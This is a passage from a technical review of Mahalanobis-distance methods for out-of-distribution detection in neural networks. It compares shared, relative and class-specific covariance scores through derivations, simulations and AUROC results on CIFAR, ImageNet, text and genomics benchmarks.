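Kamoi and Kobayashi say that their score does as well as the original on unseen data. This is a fair summary of all the pairs, but someone who deploys either detector could find that it scores 20 or 30 points below the other on their data. These gaps are also weak evidence about the Gaussian fits themselves, because the tuning can cause gaps of this size. On the pair in the third row, for example, Lee and colleagues reported 95.5% for the class-wise score with FGSM tuning, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi got 67.5%. The comparison on penultimate features, which involves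 no tuning, is better evidence, but it covers only one network and one OOD set.

If the distance captures information that the classifier ignores, it should work well together with a softmax-based detector. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN's score to the regression that weights the layers. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, ODIN alone reached an AUROC of 81.1%, the single Gaussian 88.1%, and the combination 96.9%. Across the 12 comparisons with detectors tuned on SVHN (or on CIFAR-10 where SVHN was the training set), adding ODIN improved on the single Gaussian in six and made it worse in two. Both declines were on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the AUROC on LSUN fell from 76.7% to 56.4%. The two kinds of score seem to complement each other, but the regression weights can fail to carry over to new data.

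Labels matter more for adversarial examples. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried four attacks. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet and the attack DeepFool, the class-wise score reached 85.3% and the single Gaussian 73.5%, even though both detectors had DeepFool images to tune on. In the other 23 comparisons where the detectors could tune on the attack, the two scores differed by less than three points. The class-wise score was ahead in all 12 comparisons that involved DeepFool or another attack, CW. A likely reason is that DeepFool moves an image only just across the boundary to another class, so the image's features end up between two class means, which is not unusual under a single Gaussian.

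The effect also depends on how a network learns. Metric-learning networks classify a new image by its distance to a few labelled examples. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained one such network, a prototypical network, on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and used the handwritten letters of EMNIST as OOD inputs. Euclidean distance from the mean scored 84.71% and the single Gaussian 80.34%. For an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, the scores were 47.48% and 80.65%. Kamoi and Kobayashi take this as a sign that low-variance directions are informative in ordinary classifiers but not always in other networks, and they advise caution with new architectures or datasets.

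### Near OOD

None of the OOD sets that Kamoi and Kobayashi used with their CIFAR networks is a clean test of near OOD. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR images, and LSUN contains scenes rather than single objects. TinyImageNet is closer in subject, since it also shows animals and vehicles, but resizing can leave artifacts in its images. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), made two versions each of TinyImageNet and LSUN at CIFAR's size of 32 by 32 pixels, one by cropping larger images and one by shrinking them. *CSI* (2020) points out that the shrunken versions contain artificial noise from resizing, and uses corrected versions alongside them.

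This noise can make detection look easier than it is. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the original LSUN images with several resizing methods, and the results of existing detectors varied widely with the method. The crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel, produces images most like the standard test set, and it gave unusually low error rates. Low-variance directions might also pick up resizing noise, because ordinary CIFAR images do not contain it. High scores on shrunken TinyImageNet or LSUN are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects. The SVHN result does not have this problem, but it only concerns far OOD.

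Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, ran the missing test. They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on each of the two CIFAR sets, used the other set as OOD, and measured AUROC in per cent:

| Trained on | OOD set | Single-Gaussian | Class-wise | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 52.88 | 74.91 | 80.14 |
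| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.81 | 88.49 | 89.27 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the single Gaussian does little better than chance. Its covariance includes the wide spread of the class means, so an image whose features fall among the known classes gets a score typical of the training data. The class-wise score is 22 points better but still worse than the softmax baseline that both methods were meant to improve on. When the training and test datasets are swapped, the single Gaussian still works somewhat, 4.7 points behind the class-wise score.

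Ren and colleagues also computed the partial distance for the CIFAR-100 network, adding the components of the within-class covariance one by one from highest variance to lowest. The AUROC rose to 79.72% with 76 components, then fell as they added the low-variance ones. When they started with the lowest-variance components instead, leaving out the high-variance ones made detection worse. This is the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi saw with house numbers. Ren and colleagues suggest that the high-variance directions distinguish the classes, while the rest describe features common to both datasets.

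Both findings can be true because they concern different inputs. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in much more than their subject, so they can break many of the regularities that Doorenbos and colleagues describe. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small colour photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles, so an unseen class may differ from the known ones only in the directions that separate classes. Ren and colleagues accept that the single Gaussian performs well on far OOD. The network also matters, since *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* later found that low-variance directions dominate detection in some pretrained models but not in others.

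The near-OOD result comes from one architecture and two datasets of the same origin, and a study of text classifiers shows that it does not hold everywhere. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) used CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant with 150 known types of request, called intents, and 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. Ren and colleagues count this dataset as near OOD. Podolskiy and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to recognise the 150 intents, and the class-wise score then reached an AUROC of 98.4%. The single-Gaussian score was about as good, and it fell less when they reduced the amount of training data.

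Podolskiy and colleagues traced this to the shape of the feature space. Training gathered each intent into a tight cluster around its mean, so the known requests lay close to a subspace with no more dimensions than there are intents. Unfamiliar requests lay farther from it, and their distance terms were large from about the 150th component onwards. Neither RoBERTa without this training nor a convolutional network with it showed this pattern. Even with the trained RoBERTa, the class-wise score failed to detect some unfamiliar requests that were very close to a known intent. For example, it accepted a request to read out a friend's text message because the assistant had an intent for sending one.

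## Subtracting one fit from the other

The single Gaussian barely beat chance at telling CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images it was fitted to, but Ren and colleagues found a use for it in the same paper. They subtract its distance from the class-wise distance:

$$r(z)=\min_c\left[d_c^2(z)-d_0^2(z)\right]$$

Here $d_c^2$ is the class-wise distance to the mean of class $c$, and $d_0^2$ is the single-Gaussian distance. The difference is called the relative Mahalanobis distance. On that pair of datasets, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%.

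### A class model against a background model

The idea came from earlier work on deep generative models, which learn a density for whole images or sequences. Ren and others had found that this density can be a poor sign of OOD inputs, and they replaced it with a likelihood ratio. One model describes the data in detail, a second describes the background, and the score compares the two. With Gaussians, the logarithm of the ratio is

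$$\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)}=-\frac12\left[d_c^2(z)-d_0^2(z)\right]+\frac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{\text{all}}}{\det\Sigma_{\text{within}}}$$

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by the relative score gives the same order as ranking them by their largest likelihood ratio. An input counts as abnormal if the background Gaussian fits it better than any class Gaussian does, even if its likelihood under the classes is not low.

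The algorithm fits both Gaussians to the same training features, computes the $K+1$ distances of a new input, subtracts the overall distance from each class distance and keeps the smallest difference. Compared with the class-wise score, this takes one more matrix inversion, plus one more distance per input, and there is nothing to tune. The overall distance is the same for all classes, so subtracting it changes the ranking of inputs but not which class is nearest.

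### Which terms cancel

A short derivation shows why the overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus the between-class one. The deviation of a training feature vector from the overall mean has two parts:

$$z_i-\mu=(z_i-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu)$$

Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging over the training set produces cross terms, but they vanish because the deviations from a class mean add up to zero within the class. That leaves

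$$\Sigma_{\text{all}}=\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\Sigma_{\text{between}},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{between}}=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top$$

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the between-class part has rank at most $K-1$. The centred class means, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and they span at most $K-1$ dimensions.

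The next step is to whiten the features, which means rescaling them so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix:

$$x=\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

In these coordinates, the class-wise distance is ordinary squared length. The axes can be rotated so that the first $r\le K-1$ of them span the centred class means and the between-class covariance is diagonal, with variance $\beta_j$ along axis $j$. Let $m_{cj}$ be the coordinate of class $c$'s mean on that axis. The overall variance is then $1+\beta_j$ along the first $r$ axes and exactly 1 along all the others, and the two distances are

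$$d_c^2=\sum_{j\le r}(x_j-m_{cj})^2+\sum_{j>r}x_j^2$$

$$d_0^2=\sum_{j\le r}\frac{x_j^2}{1+\beta_j}+\sum_{j>r}x_j^2$$

The second sum is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, at most nine of the 512 directions remain.

This cancellation is exact, even for covariances estimated from a small sample, because the decomposition is an identity about the training set. Ren and colleagues describe it as approximate. It remains exact under the common practice of adding a small constant to the diagonal, provided both matrices get the same constant, but not if the two matrices are shrunk by different amounts.

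Completing the square shows what happens in a direction that remains:

$$(x-m)^2-\frac{x^2}{1+\beta}=\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\left(x-\left(1+\frac1\beta\right)m\right)^2-\frac{m^2}{\beta}$$

If the class means are far apart compared with the spread inside a class, $\beta$ is large and this term is close to the class-wise term. As $\beta$ falls, the term's weight shrinks and its centre moves away from the overall mean. With $\beta=0.5$, the weight is one third, and the point scored as most normal is three times as far from the overall mean as the class mean is. This is an odd location, but the low weight limits its effect on the score.

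The gradual loss of weight matters for ImageNet, where the means of the 1,000 classes can span the whole feature space of a network with 768 features. No direction then has to cancel, and the subtraction only reduces the weight of directions in which the classes are poorly separated.

### A simulation with one informative direction

Ren and colleagues built an artificial example to show why the class-wise score fails. Each input has 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first feature averages −1 in one known class and +1 in the other, and the remaining 1,023 average zero in both. The unseen inputs come from two other classes, whose first feature averages −3 and +3. Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 inputs per known class and tested on 100 inputs from each of the four classes.

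Dividing by the standard deviation puts the known classes at −4 and +4 and the unseen ones at −12 and +12, so $\beta$ is 16. The average contributions to each score are then:

| Contribution | Known class | Unseen class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,023 uninformative features, to either distance | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| First feature, to the class-wise distance | 1 | 65 |
| First feature, to the single-Gaussian distance | 1 | 8.5 |
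| First feature, to the relative score | 0 | 56.5 |

The uninformative features add the same amount on average to known and unseen inputs, but that amount varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 45. The class-wise distance of a random unseen input therefore exceeds that of a random known input by about 64 on average, with a standard deviation of about 66. Treating this difference as normally distributed gives an AUROC of 83%, close to the 83.13% that Ren and colleagues report. The match is partly luck, because a test set of this size has a random error of about two points.

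The single Gaussian's variance includes the gap between the known classes, so the advantage of unseen inputs shrinks from 64 to about 7.5, while the noise stays almost the same. The resulting AUROC is about 55%.

The relative score removes all of that noise. Known inputs score about 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and inputs from unseen classes score about 56 with a standard deviation of 15. The AUROC should be indistinguishable from 100%, which is what Ren and colleagues report. They saw the same pattern in the features of a one-layer network trained to separate the two known classes.

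Both Gaussians fit an unseen input badly, but the class Gaussian fits far worse, and the resulting gap between the two log-likelihoods makes detection possible. The paper is wrong to claim that the log-likelihoods are nearly equal for such an input because neither Gaussian fits it. Its own histogram shows unseen inputs with clearly positive scores.

The example also favours the relative score by construction, since the unseen classes differ from the known ones only along the direction that separates the known classes. The same calculation gives quite different results when the unseen inputs lie elsewhere (AUROC in per cent):

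| Where the unseen inputs lie | Single-Gaussian | Class-wise | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the known classes, at −3 and +3 | 55 | 83 | 100 |
| Midway between the known classes, at 0 | 49 | 56 | 99 |
| At −1 and +1, but shifted by 2 in another feature | 83 | 83 | 50 |

In the last row, the unseen inputs are as far from the known classes as in the first, but they are shifted in a direction where subtracting one fit from the other cancels the shift. The relative score then detects them no better than chance, however large the shift.

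*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same split but keeps both parts. It whitens the features by the within-class covariance, then splits them into the directions in which the class means differ most and the remaining directions. Its score is a weighted sum of the distance to the nearest class mean in the first part and the distance to the mean of all the training data in the second. Apart from the squaring, the class-wise score weights both parts equally, and the relative score gives the second part no weight. For an ImageNet ResNet with 2,048 features, Chen and colleagues weight the second part five times as heavily as the first. They report that the second part alone detects OOD images better than other subspace methods and some detectors based on the classifier's output, so the part that the relative score discards can help with detection.

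### Results for networks trained from scratch

Ren and colleagues compared the scores on three near-OOD tasks, using networks trained only on the in-distribution data. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Trained on | OOD set | Class-wise | Relative | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
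| Genomics, 10 classes | Genomics, 60 other classes | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |

The relative score beat the class-wise score on all three tasks. It beat the softmax baseline by a much smaller margin, less than a point on the two CIFAR tasks and 2.5 points on genomics. Most of the gain from the subtraction therefore made up for the class-wise score being worse than the baseline.

For the CIFAR-100 network, Ren and colleagues also measured the distance along each principal component of the within-class covariance. CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 components with the highest variance, but about equally far along the rest. The remaining components still made up a large part of the total distance, but they contributed almost nothing after subtraction. The relative score also did slightly better than the best partial distance (81.08% against 79.72%), and it doesn't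 require choosing a cut-off using OOD images.

The genomics task uses stretches of bacterial DNA, each 250 letters long. The network learns to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences come from 60 others. The class-wise score's AUROC fell as the network became more accurate. At training step 50,000, test accuracy was 82.20% and the AUROC was 66.19%. By step 500,000, accuracy had risen to 85.71% and the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. Stopping training at step 50,000 would still have left the class-wise score below the relative score's final AUROC of 68.98%.

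The likelihood ratio can also help when the densities are not Gaussian. Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a density, and repeated the CIFAR-100 task. Dividing by the background density raised the AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34%. This gain was smaller than the six points from subtracting Gaussians, and the final AUROC was also lower. This may be because nothing forces two separately trained flows to agree in the uninformative directions.

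A second set of results comes from Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. They used the OpenOOD benchmark, with an 18-layer ResNet for the CIFAR sets and a vision transformer for ImageNet. These are average AUROCs in per cent:

| Trained on | OOD sets | Class-wise | Relative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
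| CIFAR-10 | near | 85.41 | 89.83 | 4.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.15 | 92.42 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 58.86 | 80.17 | 21.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 69.29 | 82.97 | 13.68 |
| ImageNet | near | 78.97 | 80.03 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet | far | 92.57 | 92.59 | 0.02 |

On CIFAR-10 images, their CIFAR-100 network had a class-wise AUROC of 55.87%, 19 points below the figure that Ren and colleagues got with a different architecture. The relative scores were much closer, at 77.75% and 81.01%, so the relative score seems to depend less on the network, at least for this pair of datasets. But the softmax baseline reached 78.48% with their network, slightly higher than the relative score, whereas the relative score had a small lead in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

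More surprisingly, the subtraction improved far-OOD detection. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 90.19% to 92.25% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 70.24% to 85.10% for the CIFAR-100 network, although Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments suggest that the cancelled directions can detect SVHN's house numbers. For these networks, the cancelled terms added more noise than signal even on inputs that look nothing like the training data.

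ImageNet gains least, which fits the derivation, since its 1,000 class means can span all 768 features and no term has to cancel. The network is also a different kind, so the number of classes may not fully explain the smaller gain. Pre-training matters too, since *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that, among recent vision networks, the largest gains were in models that were pre-trained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

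### A known cluster or a new one

Linderman, Chen and Linderman give a second justification for the relative score. They show that, under a Dirichlet process mixture model, it approximates the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one.

A Dirichlet process mixture is a mixture model with no limit on the number of clusters, so the next point always has some chance of starting a new one. Before anything is known about the point, its chance of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the number of points already in that cluster, and its chance of starting a new one is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ equals the average class size, the point is as likely in advance to start a new class as to join a known class of average size.

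In the version that matters here, every cluster is Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, and the cluster means themselves come from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$. The training classes are the existing clusters. When a new feature vector $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule combines the starting chances with how well each option explains $z$:

$$\text{odds of a known class}=\frac{\sum_c N_c\,p(z\mid\text{class }c)}{\alpha\,p(z\mid\text{new class})}$$

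For large classes, $p(z\mid\text{class }c)$ is close to the Gaussian of the class-wise fit. The mean of a new class is unknown, so its density averages over the possible means, which gives a wider Gaussian around $\mu$ with covariance $S+\Sigma_{\text{within}}$. This Gaussian serves as the background model. If the classes are equally large, changing $\alpha$ shifts the log-odds of every input by the same amount, so it only moves the threshold.

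The remaining question is when this wider Gaussian matches the background Gaussian of Ren and colleagues, whose covariance is $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$. The formal result sets $S=\Sigma_{\text{all}}$, which makes the covariance $\Sigma_{\text{all}}+\Sigma_{\text{within}}$. It then states conditions under which the extra term does not matter. The journal version of the paper, by Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2026), includes a proof with explicit error bounds. It requires the following:

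- All classes must have the same size, and that size must be large compared with the number of features. The error from this source is of the order of the number of features divided by the class size. That is about 0.1 for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features and about 1 for a CIFAR-100 network.
- The within-class variance must be tiny compared with the overall variance in every direction. To keep one of the error terms below 1 with 768 features, the bound requires a ratio of at most 1/768, or 0.13%.

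Even then, the log-odds can differ from minus half the relative score by a constant plus up to $\log K$, because the odds sum over all the classes while the relative score uses only the best one.

The second condition cannot hold if there are more features than $K-1$. The within-class variance equals the overall variance in every direction orthogonal to the centred class means, so the ratio there is 1. This is true even when the classes are very compact. Yang and colleagues trained networks on narrow image collections such as satellite photographs and tissue samples, and in five of their eight datasets the within-class part made up at most 7% of the total variance. But that figure sums the variance over all directions, and the ratio is still 1 in each direction where the class means coincide.

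With $S=\Sigma_{\text{all}}$, the wider Gaussian has twice the variance of the class Gaussians in those directions, so the subtraction removes only half of each uninformative term. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the log-odds would then reach an AUROC of about 95%, compared with 83% for the class-wise score and 100% for the relative score.

A simple way around this is to use the between-class covariance for $S$, which is also more natural because $S$ is supposed to describe how class means are scattered. The wider Gaussian then has covariance $\Sigma_{\text{between}}+\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, which is exactly $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$, and the second condition is no longer needed. In their CIFAR experiments, Linderman and colleagues set $S$ to the covariance of the class means, and the average AUROCs of the mixture model and the relative score matched to within 0.01 points. For ImageNet they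 used the covariance of all the data, and the two differed slightly, with 79.28% against 80.03% on near OOD and 92.70% against 92.59% on far OOD.

In the simulation, with this choice of $S$ and $\alpha$ equal to the class size, an input whose first feature is exactly +1, and so at a class mean, has odds of about 6.6 to 1 in favour of a known class, a probability of 87%. At +3, those odds are below one in 100 billion.

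The mixture model shows that the relative score assumes the means of unseen classes are scattered in the same way as those of known classes, and that their images vary around those means as known images do. This is a reasonable guess for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes are of similar kinds, but much less natural for house numbers.

Even for similar classes, the assumption is too strict when there are few of them. With ten classes, the fit treats the variance of class means as zero outside the nine directions they span. That zero results from the number of classes and is not evidence of where an eleventh class would lie. If the eleventh class's mean had a component outside those directions, adding the class to the training set would add a tenth direction, but until then the relative score would ignore that component. The class-wise score would include it, along with the noise from all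 the other directions. Linderman and colleagues use the same framework to relax a different assumption, that all classes share one covariance.

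## The case for a separate covariance for each class

The class-wise and relative scores both use one matrix, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, to measure distance from every class mean. Lee and colleagues justified this shared covariance by showing that Gaussian classes with the same covariance give class probabilities in the form of a softmax classifier, but the converse does not hold. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) object in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* that a softmax classifier does not force its classes to have the same spread.

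Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs. The two clusters had visibly different covariances, although the network ended in an ordinary softmax. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo did the same with four digits and three penultimate features in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), and one class spread out mainly along a single axis. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about networks with 512 features, but Linderman and colleagues also found that the covariances of ImageNet's classes differ by more than sampling error can explain.

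The objection is stronger for the inner layers. Lee and colleagues' derivation concerns features that feed directly into the last linear layer. Several nonlinear layers lie between an inner layer and the softmax, so a shared covariance in the final features would imply nothing about the shape of the classes in the inner layer. Lee and colleagues' full detector still fits a shared covariance at every block.

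### Why the distance needs a log-determinant

With separate covariances, the logarithm of each class's density is

$$\log p(z\mid c)=-\frac12\left[d_c^2(z)+\log\det\Sigma_c\right]+\text{constant}$$

where $d_c^2$ now uses the class's own $\Sigma_c$. The log-determinant now differs between classes, so Ahuja and colleagues score inputs by the full log-density instead of the distance alone.

Suppose two classes in ten dimensions have the same centre, but the standard deviation in every direction is 1 for the tight class and 2 for the loose one. A point at a squared Euclidean distance of 12 from the centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 12 under the tight class and 3 under the loose one, so distance alone would assign it to the loose class. But the log-density also depends on the log-determinant of the covariance, which is 0 for the tight class and $10\log 4\approx 13.9$ for the loose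 one. Without the shared constant, the log-density is −6 under the tight class and about −8.4 under the loose one, so the point's density is about 11 times as high under the tight class.

The omission can also change which of two inputs looks more abnormal. For example, the two centres could be far apart, with one input at a squared Euclidean distance of 12 from the tight centre and another at 40 from the loose centre. The first input looks more abnormal by Mahalanobis distance (12 versus 10), but the second looks more abnormal by log-density (−11.9 versus −6).

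Density is preferable to distance alone because a loose class takes up more space. In this example, the loose class covers $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times the volume of the tight class, and a threshold on distance accepts everything in that volume. If the model is right, a threshold on density accepts the smallest possible volume for a given false-alarm rate, which is the best choice when OOD inputs could fall anywhere.

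This has a drawback, since the second input above is a typical member of the loose class. With 512 features, a class whose standard deviations are 10% larger than another's has a log-determinant 98 higher, while the squared distances of normal images vary by only about 32. A density threshold therefore produces most of its false alarms in the loosest classes. Getting similar false-alarm rates for all classes would require a separate threshold for each class.

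The log-determinant is easy to omit in practice. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, from the open-source detector library pytorch-ood, the documentation defines the score as the negative log-likelihood of a mixture with one covariance per class. The fitting code computes the log-determinants, but the scoring code leaves them out and returns the smallest distance. According to a code comment, this doesn't change the ranking because the omitted terms are constant for each class. That would be true only if the terms were also equal across classes, an assumption that separate covariances are meant to remove.

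### Results on reduced features

Ahuja and colleagues compared Gaussians with a shared covariance, Gaussians with a separate covariance per class, and a mixture of several Gaussians per class. Before fitting these, they reduced the features with principal component analysis, which kept 99.5% of the variance and removed up to 90% of the dimensions. The table gives some of their AUROCs in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

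| Network and layer | OOD set | Shared | Separate | Mixture per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, last | SVHN | 90.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| ResNet, last | LSUN | 79.8 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| ResNet, inner | LSUN | 84.3 | 82.9 | 75.3 |
| DenseNet, last | SVHN | 77.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| DenseNet, innermost tested | SVHN | 51.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

Across all three networks, including one trained on handwritten digits, the separate fit beat the shared one in 13 of 18 comparisons on OOD images and never fell more than two points behind. Its average lead was 1.4 points at the last layer, 5.5 at the layer before it and 7.3 at the innermost. This fits the argument that the shared covariance is least justified inside the network. The mixture has even more parameters, and its results were less consistent.

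However, the way the features were prepared may have hurt the shared fit. Ahuja and colleagues reduced the dimensions partly because separate covariances are hard to estimate in many dimensions, but a shared covariance needs that reduction much less. Kamoi and Kobayashi's class-wise score, which kept the low-variance directions of a different ResNet, reached 93.92% on SVHN, slightly above the separate fit in the first row.

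In the follow-up by Ndiour and colleagues, 29 components held 99.5% of the variance of the 512 features in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so projecting onto them discards the other 483 dimensions. They warn that an OOD input can land close to the training data after this projection, so they also measured the length of the discarded part of the feature vector. On SVHN, this length alone reached an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 95.0% for separate covariances in the reduced space and 95.2% for the shared-covariance baseline.

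Across all their networks and layers, separate covariances beat that baseline in 13 of 20 comparisons, by up to 13.5 points, and never fell more than 2.2 points below it. Ndiour and colleagues chose the number of components using TinyImageNet as a practice OOD set, so this version relied on some OOD data.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Neither of these papers tests near OOD on the CIFAR networks. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, do, and their results are the strongest evidence for separate covariances. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian with its own covariance to the features of each class and scores a new input by the density of the whole mixture:

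$$p(z)=\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,p(z\mid c)$$

A low density marks the input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, DDU uses the softmax probabilities. If these are nearly equal, the input is familiar but ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. DDU also trains the network with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It needs no OOD data, input pre-processing or combination of layers.

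Mukhoti and colleagues also replaced the separate covariances with a shared one. AUROCs are percentages, and the CIFAR figures are averages over 25 training runs. ImageNet-O is a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with confidence.

| Trained on | OOD set | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.41 | 97.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.90 | 91.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 82.48 | 91.07 |
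| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.53 | 87.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 68.86 | 83.13 |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet | ImageNet-O | 64.19 | 73.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 61.68 | 71.29 |

The shared fit does better only against house numbers, and is 8 to 14 points worse on the other sets. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probabilities, reached 90.02% on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Separate covariances thus moved the detector from seven points below softmax entropy to slightly above it.

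The table does not include the relative score, which beat the class-wise score by one to four points in other experiments on the pair in the second row. Some of the 8.4 points in that row may therefore come from fixing the same problem that the relative score fixes, rather than from describing each class's shape better.

The method remains in use. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, covers DDU. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) fits the same kind of class Gaussians to features from inner layers after reducing the dimension of those features.

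### How many images a class covariance needs

The main argument against separate covariances is that they take a lot of data to estimate. A covariance over 768 features has 295,296 free entries, and ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class to estimate them from. All 1,000 classes together have about 295 million entries. On CIFAR-100, the 500 images of a class span at most 499 directions around their mean, so with 512 features at least 13 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The covariance matrix is then singular, so it has no inverse.

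Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) measured the instability that sets in before that point (*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*). They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, fitted a Gaussian to the training points, and measured the Mahalanobis distances of both groups from the fitted Gaussian. The test points lay farther away than the training points, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions and shrank with the number of training points.

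The size of this effect follows from the theory of random matrices. If $D$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images behind the estimate, the training images have an average squared distance of $D$, while new images from the same Gaussian have one of about

$$\frac{D}{1-D/n}$$

Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects for this inflation, because it affects those images too. But the distances of new images also become more scattered, which no threshold can correct. For an OOD input that differs by a shift, the gap between its score and a normal input's score, relative to this scatter, shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{1-D/n}$.

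| Fit | Features | Images per matrix | Average squared distance of a new normal image | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate | 512 | 5,000 | 570 | 95% |
| ImageNet, separate | 768 | 1,300 | 1,880 | 64% |
| ImageNet, shared | 768 | 1.3 million | 768 | nearly 100% |
| CIFAR-100, separate | 512 | 500 | no inverse | – |

Separate covariances are therefore affordable on CIFAR-10, expensive on ImageNet and impossible on CIFAR-100 without some correction.

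Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that estimation error makes the method ineffective for near OOD. In their simulation with 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, an input had to be at an unsquared distance of more than 62 to stand out. With 20,000 training points, the threshold fell to 50. With an exact covariance, normal points would lie at about 45. Points shifted by 8 standard deviations overlapped almost completely with normal ones, while a shift of 32 was easy to detect.

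Estimation error explains only part of that overlap. A shift of 8 adds 64 to the squared distance, which varies by about 63 among normal points. Even the exact covariance would give an AUROC of only about 76%, compared with roughly 71% when the covariance is estimated from 5,000 training points. Most of the difficulty in this example comes from having 2,000 dimensions, and a shared covariance would not remove it.

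Their tests on real networks don't show a clear disadvantage for separate covariances either. They used a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features, trained on CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features, trained on CIFAR-100, and scored inputs by the bare distance (AUROC in per cent):

| Trained on | OOD set | Shared | Separate | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 78.18 | 85.91 | 87.38 |
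| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.13 | 89.33 | 93.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 65.65 | 69.42 | 73.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.82 | 81.31 | 75.21 |

Separate covariances are better than a shared one on near OOD and slightly worse on house numbers, as in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment. But plain Euclidean distance, which estimates no covariance, beats both in three of the four rows. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no version is best everywhere.

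Separate covariances do surprisingly well on CIFAR-100, given that each matrix is singular in both experiments. (Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR network has 640 features.) A singular matrix can be inverted only after a numerical fix, typically adding a tiny constant to the diagonal; pytorch-ood, for example, adds 0.000001. Dividing by such a small number makes the distance very large in every direction that the class's training images do not span. The score then mostly measures how far a new image lies outside the span of each class's training images. This may well be a useful signal, but it no longer tests whether the class has the shape that the Gaussian describes.

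Separate covariances also require more computation. With a shared matrix, the detector transforms each new feature vector once and then computes ordinary distances to the class means. With separate matrices, it needs a different transformation for each class. For 1,000 classes and 768 features, that takes about 590 million multiplications per image instead of about 1.4 million.

### A prior that pulls each class towards the shared covariance

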